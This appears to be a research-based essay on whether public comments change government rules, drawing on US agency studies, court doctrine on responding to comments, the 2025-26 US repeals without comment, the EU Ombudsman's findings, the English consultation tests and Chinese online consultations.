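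The contractors who sort the EPA's comments make mistakes too, and software could well make fewer. But the software's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, and if several agencies use the same model, all of them could missort comments from the same kinds of people.

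## Is the policy already settled when the comment period opens?

An agency reads public comments after it has drafted a policy. Many people who study rulemaking think the agency has made the important choices by then, and that comments adjust only the details. They think it makes those choices at the pre-proposal stage, the months or years before it publishes anything, when it talks mostly to people it already knows.

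Elliott's comparison of public comment to Kabuki theater was a version of this argument. He thought the EPA learned from outsiders through meetings with trade associations, roundtables, and "trial balloons" floated in speeches or leaks to the trade press, rather than through public comment, as Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) recount in *Rulemaking in the Shade*. Officials need not record such conversations if they take place before a draft is out. After that, they generally have to avoid private contacts about the draft or record them in the docket.

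If the policy is already settled when the comment period opens, a study that compares the draft with the final rule will miss the influence that came before the draft. In Libgober's model, a group can do well without commenting if the agency already knows what the group wants, and a phone call is an easy way to tell the agency.

### Why a published draft is hard to change

By the time an agency publishes a draft, it has already put a lot of work into it. The EPA took an average of about four years to develop each of the 90 drafts that Wagner and her co-authors studied, and commissioned more than 20 studies from contractors for each. It then took only another year and a half to finish each rule. Staff have also negotiated a consensus inside the government, and a big change would reopen those negotiations.

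The law also discourages agencies from making large changes after the comment period. The APA requires them to give notice of what they propose, and courts have inferred that a final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of its draft. This means, roughly, that people who read the draft should have been able to foresee the final rule and comment on it. If they couldn't, the agency has to publish a revised proposal and take comments again, or risk having a court strike down the rule. In 2005 a federal appeals court threw out an EPA rule on monitoring requirements because the agency had "flip flopped" after the comment period.

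An agency can run into this problem even when commenters suggested the change. In *Shell Oil v. EPA* (1991), commenters had raised the issues, but the court still held that the EPA had not given the public a meaningful chance to comment on them. The ruling makes sense because a company that was happy with the draft had no reason to comment, and it could hardly be expected to read everyone else's letters in case one persuaded the agency.

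The doctrine protects the right to comment, but it also gives officials a reason to finish the substantive work on a rule before the comment period opens. A senior government attorney told the political scientist William West that the aim was to "get it right the first time". To do that, an agency needs reliable technical facts early, and the companies it regulates usually have them. Those companies can also sue, so the agency benefits from learning their objections before it publishes the text.

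West also suggested that the doctrine favours deletions, since removing a requirement is less likely to surprise people than adding one. The drone rule fits this quite well. The FAA's biggest change was to delete the internet channel, but when Brennan complained that the rule had strayed too far from the draft, he cited an addition, the broadcast module. If West is right, a company that wants a requirement removed has an easier task than an environmental group that wants a new one.

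An agency can limit the problem by describing several options in its draft and asking about each, because readers can then foresee that it might adopt any of them. Agencies can therefore still change their minds under the doctrine, but doing so is easier if they decide early which changes they might be willing to make.

### The EPA and the companies it regulated

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to limit toxic air pollution from more than 100 categories of industry, from boat building to coke ovens. For most existing plants, the limits had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12% in the industry. The EPA needed to know a great deal about the plants to work that out, so it had to ask their owners.

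The EPA kept logs of its contacts with outsiders before each draft, although the law didn't require them. Wagner, Barnes and Peters used these logs, the comments and the EPA's published explanations to follow 90 of its rules from start to finish.

| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts with the EPA before the draft | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the draft | 35 | 2.4 |

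Industry and the EPA had 84 informal contacts per rule, through meetings, calls and letters, and another 86 exchanges in connection with the agency's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the drafts.

Environmental groups had focused on the timetable. Courts had set deadlines for 73% of the rules, probably because environmental groups sued the EPA for running late. The deadlines got the rules written, but the authors suspect that the rush also made the EPA more dependent on companies for information.

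The gap in contacts is very large, but it measures access rather than influence. The study could not test whether the early conversations changed the drafts, because there were no earlier versions to compare them with. About half of industry's contacts came from EPA requests for information that the agency needed to carry out the law.

The drafts did not settle everything. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. About 83% of the changes weakened the rule. The EPA rejected around a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments.

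These figures fit poorly with the simplest version of the claim, because companies that had got all they wanted before publication would have had little left to ask for. They may have won the basic framework in private and then used the comment period to weaken the details, which is how Wagner and her colleagues tend to see it. Or the EPA may have proposed stricter rules than it expected to keep.

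They think over-proposal probably did not protect the public. Courts judge an agency's answer to each objection separately, so an overall compromise does not help the agency in court, and the EPA could not know in advance how many objections it would receive. Courts ruled on six of the rules, and environmental groups won five of those cases. Those wins are their best evidence that some rules were too lenient, although environmental groups presumably sued over the weakest ones.

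The evidence on changes is also rougher than the evidence on contacts. The EPA's explanations seldom named the commenter, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change. They could not separate large changes from small ones. The student coders often disagreed, especially about the few changes that strengthened a rule.

### Does an early phone call work?

Susan Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011) is a more direct test. "Ex parte" here means off the record. She studied 19 transport rules that began with an advance notice, a document in which an agency asks for comments on a subject before drafting a rule. She could use the advance notice as a baseline, which the EPA study lacked, and call the people who had commented on it.

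Her team reached 133 of them by telephone. Of the 126 who answered the question, 49 said they had also communicated privately with officials about the rule. The team then checked whether each person had wanted more or less regulation than the advance notice suggested, and whether the agency had moved in that direction by the time it published a draft or gave up on the rule.

Yackee estimated that people with private contacts had an 82% chance of getting the shift they wanted, compared with 58% for people without them, after controlling for whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether the White House had reviewed the draft. The advantage looked larger on rules the agency eventually withdrew (41 points) than on rules it finished (18 points), but only 41 people in the sample had commented on withdrawn rules.

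Private contact may not explain the whole gap. Officials are more likely to talk at length with people whose requests seem sensible, and some of those people would have got what they wanted by sending a letter. Yackee's measure also records only the general direction of a rule, so it counts someone who wanted a small reduction in regulation and got a huge one as satisfied. And agencies that publish an advance notice may be unusually interested in outside views. In the years she studied, agencies started 647 rules this way and issued more than 6,000 final rules.

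Government officials, mostly from state transport departments, made up 39% of the callers. Businesses accounted for 31%, and everyone else, including unions, academics and campaign groups, for 31%. The officials rated their own influence highest, and businesses rated theirs lowest. Early access does not always go to industry, and a state engineer who knows how bridge inspections work is a good person for a federal agency to call.

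Yackee doubts that banning these conversations would be wise. Officials need candid information, and people may be less frank if every call goes into a public file. But when the calls are private, other people cannot correct what the agency hears.

### Three agencies, three habits

*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) gives a more positive account of what happens outside the comment period. It follows 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009 in three programmes: the EPA's rules on testing chemicals, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) standards for protecting workers, and the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) rules on broadcasting. It concludes that all three agencies took attentive outsiders seriously and went well beyond what the APA requires. Exchanges before, during and after the comment period influenced the rules.

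They describe the processes at the EPA and OSHA as problematic in roughly opposite ways, and find more promise in the FCC's. They explain the differences partly as adaptations to each agency's technical, political and legal circumstances. A rule on testing one chemical matters most to the few companies that make it, so the obvious danger is that nobody else will take part. A workplace standard sets employers against unions, and the dispute could drag on. OSHA has taken about four years on average to produce a new health standard, with a long record of testimony and documents.

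The FCC made its broadcast rules incrementally. An agency that expects to return to a subject can propose a less finished draft because it will have another chance to correct it. As an independent commission, the FCC also did not have to send its rules to the White House for review in those years, so it had one fewer agreement to protect when comments arrived. Its methods have drawn harsh criticism, and the paper is only cautiously optimistic about copying them.

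The two studies led by Wagner are compatible, because an agency can seriously consider every comment it receives even when many of the people affected don't comment. *Deliberative Rulemaking* cites earlier research in which only about half of the rules affecting the public drew a comment from a public interest group or anyone else outside the regulated industry and government.

### Officials who want to be left alone

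Officials can also settle a policy early to keep lobbyists out. Rachel Potter, a political scientist who used to work in the White House office that reviews rules, told Matt Grossmann of the Niskanen Center that the officials whose rules she oversaw were strategic about what they gave her and when. In her book *Bending the Rules*, she argues that agencies have their own policy goals and use procedure to protect those goals from interest groups, Congress, the courts and the president.

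She describes three sets of tools: writing, consultation and timing. To study writing, she measured the length and readability of rules, and found that agencies wrote longer, less readable ones when interest groups were watching closely and a court was likely to get involved. Long, hard-to-read rules make it more difficult for anyone to find the part they would object to.

Agencies also control the timing of rulemaking. According to Grossmann's summary of Potter's findings, agencies under pressure from interest groups design short rulemaking periods. An agency that expects opposition can publish a draft of several hundred pages and allow only a few weeks for comment. Opponents then have less time to read it, find allies and alert a member of Congress.

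To see whether such tactics affect policy, Potter followed one rule for about six years. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, required restaurants to put calorie counts on their menus, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to work out how. FDA staff believed strongly in the idea, and the pizza industry lobbied hard over the rule. Potter traced how the agency handled the procedure and how the policy changed, and concluded that the procedure affected the outcome.

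The case gives her argument some support, but the pattern in the writing has another explanation. An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to answer every possible objection in advance, which makes the text long and hard to read even if nobody wants to hide anything. Rules that attract lobbyists and lawsuits are also likely to be complicated to begin with.

Ordinary commenters lose out both in Potter's account, where officials resist lobbyists, and in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, where EPA officials rely on them. A large company can pay a lawyer to read 300 dense pages in four weeks, but someone who flies drones at weekends probably can't. Giving people little time to read a long, dense rule may therefore hold off ordinary commenters more effectively than the lobbyists it is meant to hold off.

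### The text can still move after comments close

After the comment period closes, most major rules go back to the White House review office before the final rule is published. Outsiders can ask for a meeting there, and the office generally agrees. Haeder and Yackee (2015) compared the text agencies submitted with the text they later published in *Influence and the Administrative Process*.

Groups lobbied on only 126 of the 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011. The texts of those 126 rules changed by 11% at the median and 18% on average. A policy that changes this much at the last stage was not completely settled when the comment period opened, or even when it closed.

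Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points of extra change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with about 2.3 points. Haeder and Yackee conclude that business groups lobbying alone get results and public interest groups do not, but their claim about public interest groups is too strong. Their estimate for a meeting attended only by public interest groups was larger, at about 5 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, possibly because there were too few such meetings.

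The percentages also measure how much text changed, not whether it changed in the way the lobbyists wanted. Haeder and Yackee accept that the association they found may not be causal. Their examples are more suggestive. In one, the FDA was ending an exemption for certain inhalers that used ozone-depleting substances. A group asked the White House to delay the end date for a common asthma drug, and the final rule gave the drug an extra year.

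### Drafts that changed anyway

The Social Security Administration wanted to limit the discretion of the judges who hear its benefit cases, and many members of the judges' union objected in their comments. After reading those comments, the agency sent the White House a version that still took the scheduling of hearings away from judges and set a minimum number of cases per year. The union then met with the White House review office. The final rule made the scheduling plan a three-year pilot and dropped the minimum.

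The substance clearly changed after the comment period. But the comments alone had not been enough to remove either provision, and the union brought no new documents to the meeting. The objections may have persuaded a second audience more easily because it had not spent years on the draft. The review office may also have had its own doubts.

Agencies sometimes make big reversals in response to comments, or at least after them. The FAA dropped the internet channel for drones, and in 2015 the FCC abandoned its proposal to allow "fast lanes" after nearly four million comments and a national political fight. Such reversals seem uncommon. The core policy changed in only one of the 11 rules that Marissa Golden studied. Of the 19 transport rules that Yackee studied, six failed before a draft was published and only one failed afterward. In that small sample, opponents had a much better chance of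 stopping a rule before the comment period than during it.

The comments that persuaded the FAA came from people who would have had to comply with the requirement, and they gave practical reasons why it would not work. They also asked the FAA to delete the requirement, and companies working on the internet service had reported technical problems too. The Social Security judges also knew the work that the rule would change. Industry lawyers have long said that technical objections do better at the EPA than attacks on a rule's legal basis, which matches what Shapiro found across seven agencies.

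A group that was absent from the drafting is likely to have a different kind of objection, such as that the agency asked the wrong question or ruled out the best option years ago. Wagner, Barnes and Peters point out that accepting such an objection could mean starting a second comment period, so it may be quicker for the agency to reject it and risk a lawsuit.

The obvious remedy is to ask the public earlier, before drafting a rule. In *Democratizing Rule Development* (2021), Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Glen Staszewski argue that agencies should do more to involve people who are usually missing at that stage. Yackee cites research by Keith Naughton and colleagues (2009) in which formal comments sent before a draft influenced what agencies proposed. But an early invitation can still attract mostly interest groups. All the rules Yackee studied began with one, and about 84% of the commenters in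 her sample represented such groups.

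## Does a legal duty to answer comments make a difference?

An agency may have little wish to change its draft by the time a comment period opens, but US courts require it to answer significant comments in writing and can block the rule if it doesn't. This duty very probably explains why agencies write such long replies. It is less clear that the duty makes them change their policies, because an agency can usually satisfy a court by explaining why it disagrees.

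### How the courts built the duty

The APA requires agencies to consider comments but does not explicitly require them to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how judges developed a duty to reply from the requirement to consider.

Agencies began to make much of their policy through rules in the 1960s and 1970s, and judges could tell whether an agency had considered an objection only if it had written something down. In 1968 a federal appeals court said it expected the short statement that accompanies a final rule to show which major policy issues had come up and why the agency had reacted as it did. Another went further in 1977, holding that an agency could not leave vital questions "completely unanswered". In that case, the Food and Drug Administration had set heating requirements for smoked fish to prevent botulism, but had not answered a warning that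 they would make whitefish unsaleable.

Those courts treated silence as a sign of bad reasoning, which can make a rule unlawful as "arbitrary" or "capricious". In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described answering significant comments as part of the procedure itself. The remark wasn't needed to decide the case, and the Court did not explain where in the Act it had found the duty. The statement is also in tension with the Court's 1978 ruling that judges may not invent procedures for agencies. But Levin sees little desire to undo the duty. Congress had already written similar duties into several other statutes, and most lawyers in the field think the requirement works.

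A comment usually counts as significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require the agency to change the rule. Agencies can safely ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document about something else. In between, judges can disagree about the same comment. Levin gives the example of a Treasury regulation on tax deductions for landowners who give up the right to develop their land. The New York Land Conservancy warned that a provision on sharing the proceeds if the arrangement ended might put donors off. One appeals court ruled in 2021 that Treasury had dealt with this warning too briefly. The next year, another ruled that Treasury had not needed to answer it at all, because the comment left officials to guess what the problem was.

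### The smog plan

The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows what can happen when an agency fails to address a point raised in public comments. Air pollution crosses state borders, so federal law requires each state to have a plan that keeps its emissions from seriously harming the air downwind. The EPA tightened its ozone standard in 2015, and in 2022 it proposed to reject the plans of 23 states and impose a single federal plan on them.

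The EPA chose its limits by cost-effectiveness. It worked out what various pollution controls would cost per ton of emissions and estimated how much each would reduce ozone downwind. It then required every state to control emissions up to the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which extra spending would bring very little extra improvement.

Some commenters thought the EPA had no lawful basis for rejecting the states' plans. They added that if courts agreed about some states, the federal plan would cover fewer states and a different mix of industries, and the knee in the curve might move. The Air Stewardship Coalition wrote that the EPA would then have to redo its modelling and take comments on the result.

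Courts had suspended the EPA's rejection of four states' plans before the agency finished its rule. The EPA responded by adding a provision that the federal plan would continue unchanged for the remaining states if any dropped out, but it didn't say whether the same limits would still be cost-effective. After more court orders, the plan no longer covered 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions it was supposed to address.

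The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan for the challengers while their lawsuit continued. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the new provision showed the EPA knew about the concern, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA had published a fuller explanation after the oral argument, but under the Clean Air Act judges can consider only the reasons an agency gave when it issued the rule. According to E&E News' *Supreme Court blocks EPA smog control plan*, the decision stopped the agency from enforcing the stricter limits in the 11 remaining states.

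Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, found only one comment that had raised the problem, and thought it ambiguous. She also thought the omission had probably made no difference, since the EPA's method did not appear to depend on how many states took part. If she was right, a few extra paragraphs in 2023 might have saved the plan without changing any of its limits. Levin reports that critics see the case as judges using a minor objection to block a needed rule.

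The comments influenced the policy because the Clean Air Act generally lets challengers raise only objections that somebody made during the comment period. They did not persuade the EPA, however. The commenters who wanted new modelling did not get it, and the Court instead suspended the rule without taking a view on what the limits should be.

### Do agencies answer because they fear a lawsuit?

For *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Brian Libgober and Steven Rashin hand-coded 300 comments from organisations on 30 rules at six financial regulators. They found that 80% of the comments only described facts, consequences or preferences, without warning that anyone might go to court or complain to Congress. One might expect companies to make more legal threats if fear of court drives agencies. Richer organisations were no more likely to make threats than poorer ones.

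This is good evidence that commenting isn't open bargaining, but the agencies may still have worried about being sued. A bank doesn't need to threaten a lawsuit for the Federal Reserve to know that it could sue. An informational comment can also support a later lawsuit. If a company sends cost data and the agency doesn't address it, the company can argue in court that the agency ignored an important part of the problem, which is roughly what happened to the EPA. An official may therefore see a legal risk in a letter that is correctly coded as "information".

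Levin quotes American Bar Association lawyers who made a similar point when they opposed a bill that would have given agencies a checklist of issues to discuss in every rule. They thought the checklist was unnecessary because agencies know that commenters can be relied on to raise the important issues, and prepare for them. Some of the threat's effect would then show up in the draft rule, before anyone comments.

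Another of Libgober and Rashin's results points the other way. They looked at organisations that had sued these agencies and found that nearly every lawsuit had followed a comment, which always contained a legal threat. An official who receives a comment without a threat therefore has some reason to worry less about being sued. But only a very small fraction of threats led to a lawsuit, so the official can't tell much from a comment that contains a threat. Libgober and Rashin caution that their results may not apply elsewhere, since courts may defer to financial regulators more than to other agencies, and environmental groups and companies often sue the EPA.

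Outgoing administrations offer an indirect test, because officials with only weeks to finish a rule have a motive to cut corners. In *In the Midnight Hour*, Balla, Carrigan and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 rules, including some that agencies issued between an election and the arrival of a president from the other party. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these rules had not offered fewer opportunities for public comment than others. Agencies may have followed procedure carefully to protect the rules from legal objections, since the next administration might not defend them, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. They also counted only opportunities to comment and didn't look at how well agencies answered.

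### Rules without a comment period

The APA has always had exceptions to its notice-and-comment requirement. Rules about grants, benefits, contracts, military and foreign affairs, and an agency's own procedures are exempt. For other rules, an agency can claim good cause to skip the process. A 1947 government manual gives the example of an air accident investigation that reveals an urgent need for a new safety rule. Courts have generally treated good cause as something close to an emergency power, according to *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026).

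Agencies that skip the usual comment period sometimes ask for comments afterwards. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency then collects comments, which it may act on. A direct final rule takes effect on a later date unless somebody objects, in which case the agency is supposed to withdraw it and start again with an ordinary proposal.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the best view of what agencies do when they have no legal duty to answer comments. It examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposed rule, mostly between 2007 and 2010. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them anyway, but for 26 of those they had neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing condition for the 2010 health care law and drew 4,627 comments. When agencies did respond, they often changed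 the rule.

Without the duty, agencies left about a third of these comment files unanswered. The link between answering comments and changing the rule is harder to interpret. Writing a reply may force officials to notice a mistake, or they may reply only when they already want to revise the rule. Agencies also had little room to change many of these rules, because Congress had prescribed the content or set a tight deadline.

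### The cuts of 2025 and 2026 in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal unlawful regulations without taking comments where the good cause exception allows it. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* lists ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to check their rules against. It argues that keeping an unlawful rule in force is against the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

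This argument is reasonable when a court has struck down the rule itself, since no comment could bring it back, and agencies have long skipped comments then. It is much weaker when the agency has to judge whether a ruling about one regulation makes a different one unlawful, because people may well disagree and a comment period would let them say why. *Ohio v. EPA*, which faulted an agency for not answering comments, is one of the ten decisions, so it may now help agencies repeal rules without taking comments.

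A month earlier, the health department had ended its 1971 policy of taking comments on rules about grants and benefits, which the APA doesn't require. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) says the old policy went beyond what Congress had asked for, cost the department and the public money, and made the department slower to adapt. Its offices may still take comments on such rules if they choose. The department is right that the APA exempts these rules, but the exemption covers a lot of what it does. Balla and Bunea point out in *No Further Comment* that it can now change rules on Medicaid benefits and medical research grants without asking for public comment.

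The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* found that six agencies bypassed the normal comment period for 182 of the 591 rules (about 31%) they finalized between 20 January and 31 July 2025. The agencies cited good cause for nearly two thirds of the 182 and gave no reason for a quarter of them. For more than half, they did not accept comments even afterwards.

The Union is an advocacy group that opposes these repeals. Its 31% figure doesn't show that agencies skip public comment more often than before. The GAO found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules. These figures don't show a decline either, because the two counts cover different agencies and define the categories differently.

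The kind of rule seems to have changed. Agencies have traditionally used direct final rules for matters they expected nobody to oppose, and the EPA used to withdraw one if it received a single objection. In 2025 the Union found 12 direct final rules that agencies had delayed because of objections, but none that they had yet withdrawn or altered. The Union also counted an interim rule that the White House's environmental council used to scrap its regulations on environmental reviews. The council received more than 108,000 comments, and before it had answered them, four departments issued interim rules removing or altering their own review procedures.

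The practice predates the Trump administration. In *Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for a group of states that had challenged a Biden-era direct final rule on the energy use of stoves and ovens. The Energy Department had proposed similar standards through the ordinary process in 2023 and met heavy opposition. In 2024 it issued a direct final rule based on a joint statement from industry and environmental groups, under a law that allows this when a fair range of interests agrees. Two groups of states objected on the last day of the comment period, and the department decided that their objections gave it no reason to withdraw the rule.

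Courts have ruled against the current administration too. A federal district court in Washington struck down much of a February 2026 interim rule that would have made many people facing deportation lose their appeals by default. The government had called the rule a matter of internal procedure and foreign affairs, but the court rejected both claims. The government has appealed. In June a judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, partly because the government had not taken comments. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) notes that another federal court had earlier upheld the fee.

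These rulings show that the duty still has force, but it works slowly. An interim rule applies from the first day, and a company that gains an extra year to comply may keep most of the benefit even if a judge later strikes the rule down. Courts also enforce the duty only if somebody sues. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the part of its regulations that barred recipients of federal funds from having policies with discriminatory effects, with no comment period before or after. Six months later, Hart-Curran and Kranz had found no legal challenge to the repeal.

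An agency that skipped the comment period can also make up for it later. Coghlan (2025), in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, explains that courts are less likely to strike down a rule if the agency takes comments afterwards and then issues a replacement. The Supreme Court allowed this in 2020 for a rule exempting religious employers from covering contraception. A lower court had objected that the agencies changed nothing after reading the comments, but the Supreme Court found that the APA does not require open-mindedness. An agency can therefore put a rule into force and study the objections later, when it has even less reason to change the rule than it had with a draft.

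### An ombudsman instead of a court

The European Commission cut back consultations in 2025 partly because member states' leaders had asked it that year to simplify EU law and act faster. The leaders feared that European companies were falling behind. The Commission also argues that consulting the same people repeatedly wears them out.

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration in EU institutions. Its *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) covers campaign groups' complaints about three Commission proposals, which would cut companies' sustainability duties, tackle migrant smuggling and relax environmental conditions on farm subsidies. The Commission, which had called all three urgent, replied that its guidelines were not binding law and allowed for exceptions, and that it had consulted people in other ways. It said it had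 acted quickly because demanding new duties were about to apply to companies, smuggling was developing quickly, and farmers were protesting across Europe.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration. She argued that under the Commission's interpretation, anything its leaders called urgent would count as urgent. She also found that the Commission had failed to consult a balanced range of people on the company and farming proposals. The Commission published its supporting evidence for the farming proposal more than nine months after the proposal itself, when the law had already been in place for seven months.

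In reply, the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions, and in April 2026 it listed criteria for urgency, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), Anjinho called this too vague. She was also not convinced that a call for evidence was enough, since people need to comment on the options the Commission prefers. She closed the cases and said she would watch what happened. Her inquiry led to promises about future proposals, but unlike a US court, she could not suspend the ones she had criticised.

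### The English tests

English courts review consultations more broadly than American courts do. They use four tests that grew out of a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent and that the UK Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides.

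The formative-stage test requires public bodies to consult before officials have settled a policy, which a duty to write replies does not. Public bodies in England have no general duty to consult, but if they choose to, they must do it properly, so even an optional consultation can be challenged in court.

Winning such a case doesn't necessarily change the policy. The 2014 case concerned Haringey, another London borough, which had consulted residents about cutting council tax relief for poorer households without telling them about the alternatives. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful but did not order a new consultation, since the scheme had been running for about two years. In 2007 the High Court ruled that the government had consulted unfairly about new nuclear power stations. The government consulted again and in 2008 decided to support the new stations.

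### Bodies that nobody can sue

The English tests, like the APA, usually don't apply to companies. A company can promise to reply to comments on its rules, but it can also withdraw that promise. The American health department kept a similar promise for 54 years, then ended it with a one-page notice that took effect the same day. The GAO's figures suggest that many bodies would answer at least some of the comments they ask for even without a legal duty, though they would be free to skip the awkward ones.

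Publishing reasoned answers would still be useful, because outsiders could see which objections the company had understood and could complain when it avoided answering one, as the EPA did. But the Supreme Court could stop the EPA's plan, while a company's critics would have to rely on embarrassing it, unless it had given someone outside the company the power to make it answer.

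## Do comments change policy in the EU, the UK and China?

Researchers who study the US government can work from a docket, but those who study other governments often have less evidence. In the EU they have mostly compared what interest groups asked for with the policy that followed, and in China they have mostly studied how officials reply to comments. Both kinds of research have found some signs that comments matter. Three recent sets of government rules on AI, from China, the UK and the EU, also changed a good deal after officials asked for comments, but in each case powerful people were pressing for similar changes by other means.

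### Which side is bigger in Brussels?

The political scientist Heike Klüver studied which interest groups get what they want from the EU. In *The contextual nature of lobbying* (2011), she used software to analyse the texts that groups had sent to the European Commission's consultations, covering 2,696 groups and 56 policy issues. Her method, preference attainment, measures how far a policy ends up from what each group wanted, as LSE's *Book Review* (2013) of her later book explains.

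Preference attainment measures how close a policy comes to what a group wants, not just whether the two match. Suppose a scale runs from 0, for no limits on car emissions, to 100, for very strict ones. Car makers want 20 and environmental groups want 90. The Commission starts at 70 and then proposes 60. The proposal is 30 points from the environmental groups' position and 40 from the car makers', but it has moved 10 points towards the car makers. A researcher who compares only the final distances will call the environmental groups the winners, while one who measures the movement will pick the car makers. Neither can tell whether the Commission would have proposed 60 anyway.

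Klüver found that a group's success depended on the size of its coalition compared with the other side's, and on how much attention the issue attracted. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect. Her term "coalition" covers every group on the same side of an issue, including groups that have never spoken to each other. In her account, the information, citizen support and economic power that the whole side can offer are what matter. In *The Power of Information*, she argues that the outcome is decided by the information the whole side supplies rather than by any single group's information.

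Klüver's result doesn't necessarily contradict the EPA research, which found no link between the number of form letters and their success. Klüver counted organisations, and 50 organisations probably know more between them than one organisation with 50,000 form letters. The result also fits the American finding that agencies like requests from mixed coalitions.

Her result is still a correlation. A position may attract many groups because it is sensible, or because the Commission has already hinted that it agrees, and then the larger side will win without having persuaded anyone. The sample is also smaller than the number of groups suggests, because if each of the 56 issues had two sides, she was comparing only about 112 coalitions.

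In EU environmental policy, by contrast, the type of group and the way it was organised did predict success. Groups with positions in the middle of the range also did better, as did groups that wanted no regulation. The advantage of the middle groups may partly come from how success was measured, since any compromise will land near the groups that asked for one. The advantage of groups that wanted no regulation resembles the American finding that commenters get a requirement deleted more easily than they get one added.

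Citizen groups were more successful than businesses at getting issues onto the EU's agenda, according to research described in The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*. The researcher interviewed 37 Commission officials and 148 interest representatives and used 818 media articles, again on 56 issues. Agenda-setting happens before the Commission proposes a law, so a citizen group that persuades the Commission to act may still dislike the law it gets.

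Consultations may also help the institution that holds them. In *Consultations with interest groups and the empowerment of executives*, Adriana Bunea and Robert Thomson argue that consulting interest groups early strengthens the Commission's power to set the agenda, and therefore its position in later bargaining with the European Parliament and the Council. For example, the Commission would know if a national minister wrongly claimed that an industry opposed a proposal. If Bunea and Thomson are right, comments could influence a law without changing the Commission's draft, by making the draft harder for others to amend.

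Newer research treats the drafting of a law and its adoption as separate stages, because a group can win at one and lose at the other. Some of it covers the more detailed regulations that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission publishes complete drafts of these for comment, so researchers can compare each draft with the adopted text, much as they do in the United States.

### Online consultation in China

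Chinese ministries, provinces and cities publish many draft laws and regulations online and invite comments. In *Notice the Comment?*, Balla, Wan and colleagues (2022) checked the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 provincial or city governments. Only 16 of the 58 published both comments and replies. Those 16 still had 1,233 consultations from 2004 to 2020 online, and had replied in some form in 599 of them (49%). In the rest, the government did not disclose whether it had received any comments.

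Seven of the 16, all provincial or city governments, also posted individual comments with a reply to each, which gave the researchers 653 comments to study. The table shows how officials responded when they took a position.

| | Whole consultations | Individual comments |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that took a position | 382 | 594 |
| Agreed (with all or most comments) | 72% | 40% |
| Mixed | 8% | 11% |
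| Disagreed (with all or most comments) | 20% | 49% |

The 72% is much less impressive than it looks. More than half of the consultations with a known number of comments drew seven or fewer, and the column gives a consultation with one comment the same weight as one with a thousand. It also leaves out consultations in which officials took no position or didn't reply. Governments are known to have agreed with all or most comments in about 275 of the 1,233 consultations, or 22%. The 40% for individual comments is close to what Stuart Shapiro found in American rules, although Chinese officials chose which comments to post.

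An official who agrees with a comment may not do much about it. In Jiangsu province, a commenter on education reform wanted the text to promise to "steadily advance" changes to the examination and admissions system. The education bureau replied "Agree to adopt" and changed the wording to "actively and prudently advance". Balla and his co-authors warn that replies may be "merely window dressing" and lead to no substantive change.

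Central ministries took about 42 days longer than local governments to publish a reply, wrote less and agreed less often. But only two ministries in the sample, the Ministry of Transport and the central bank, published replies. In one consultation on river traffic safety, the Ministry of Transport received 221 comments and planned to adopt 53 of them.

Officials were also more responsive to longer comments and to negative ones. The finding on length matches the American evidence. The finding on negative comments is less certain, because only about 22 comments, or 4% of those the researchers could classify, were negative.

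Most consultations in the study concerned matters such as public safety, health care and the environment. Balla and his co-authors had expected better replies on economic policy, because China promised more consultation in that area when it joined the World Trade Organization, but they found no significant difference. Earlier research had found that Chinese governments were more likely to consult on local issues and on subjects that were not geopolitically sensitive. We can therefore learn little from this evidence about the decisions the leadership cares about most.

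### A health reform that changed

The best evidence that comments change Chinese policy comes from a national health care reform. In 2008 the central government published a plan, collected 27,899 comments online and then issued a revised draft. Yoel Kornreich (2019), in *Authoritarian responsiveness*, tested whether a random 2% of the comments, about 560, predicted the revisions. According to Balla and his co-authors, the government was more likely to change a provision when more comments asked for the change.

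Kornreich also controlled for media coverage and for what the ministries themselves wanted, which few of the American studies do. This makes it harder to attribute the result to press coverage or bureaucratic politics. He concludes that comments did affect the revisions, and that the government listened more to the people who had to carry out the policy than to other groups.

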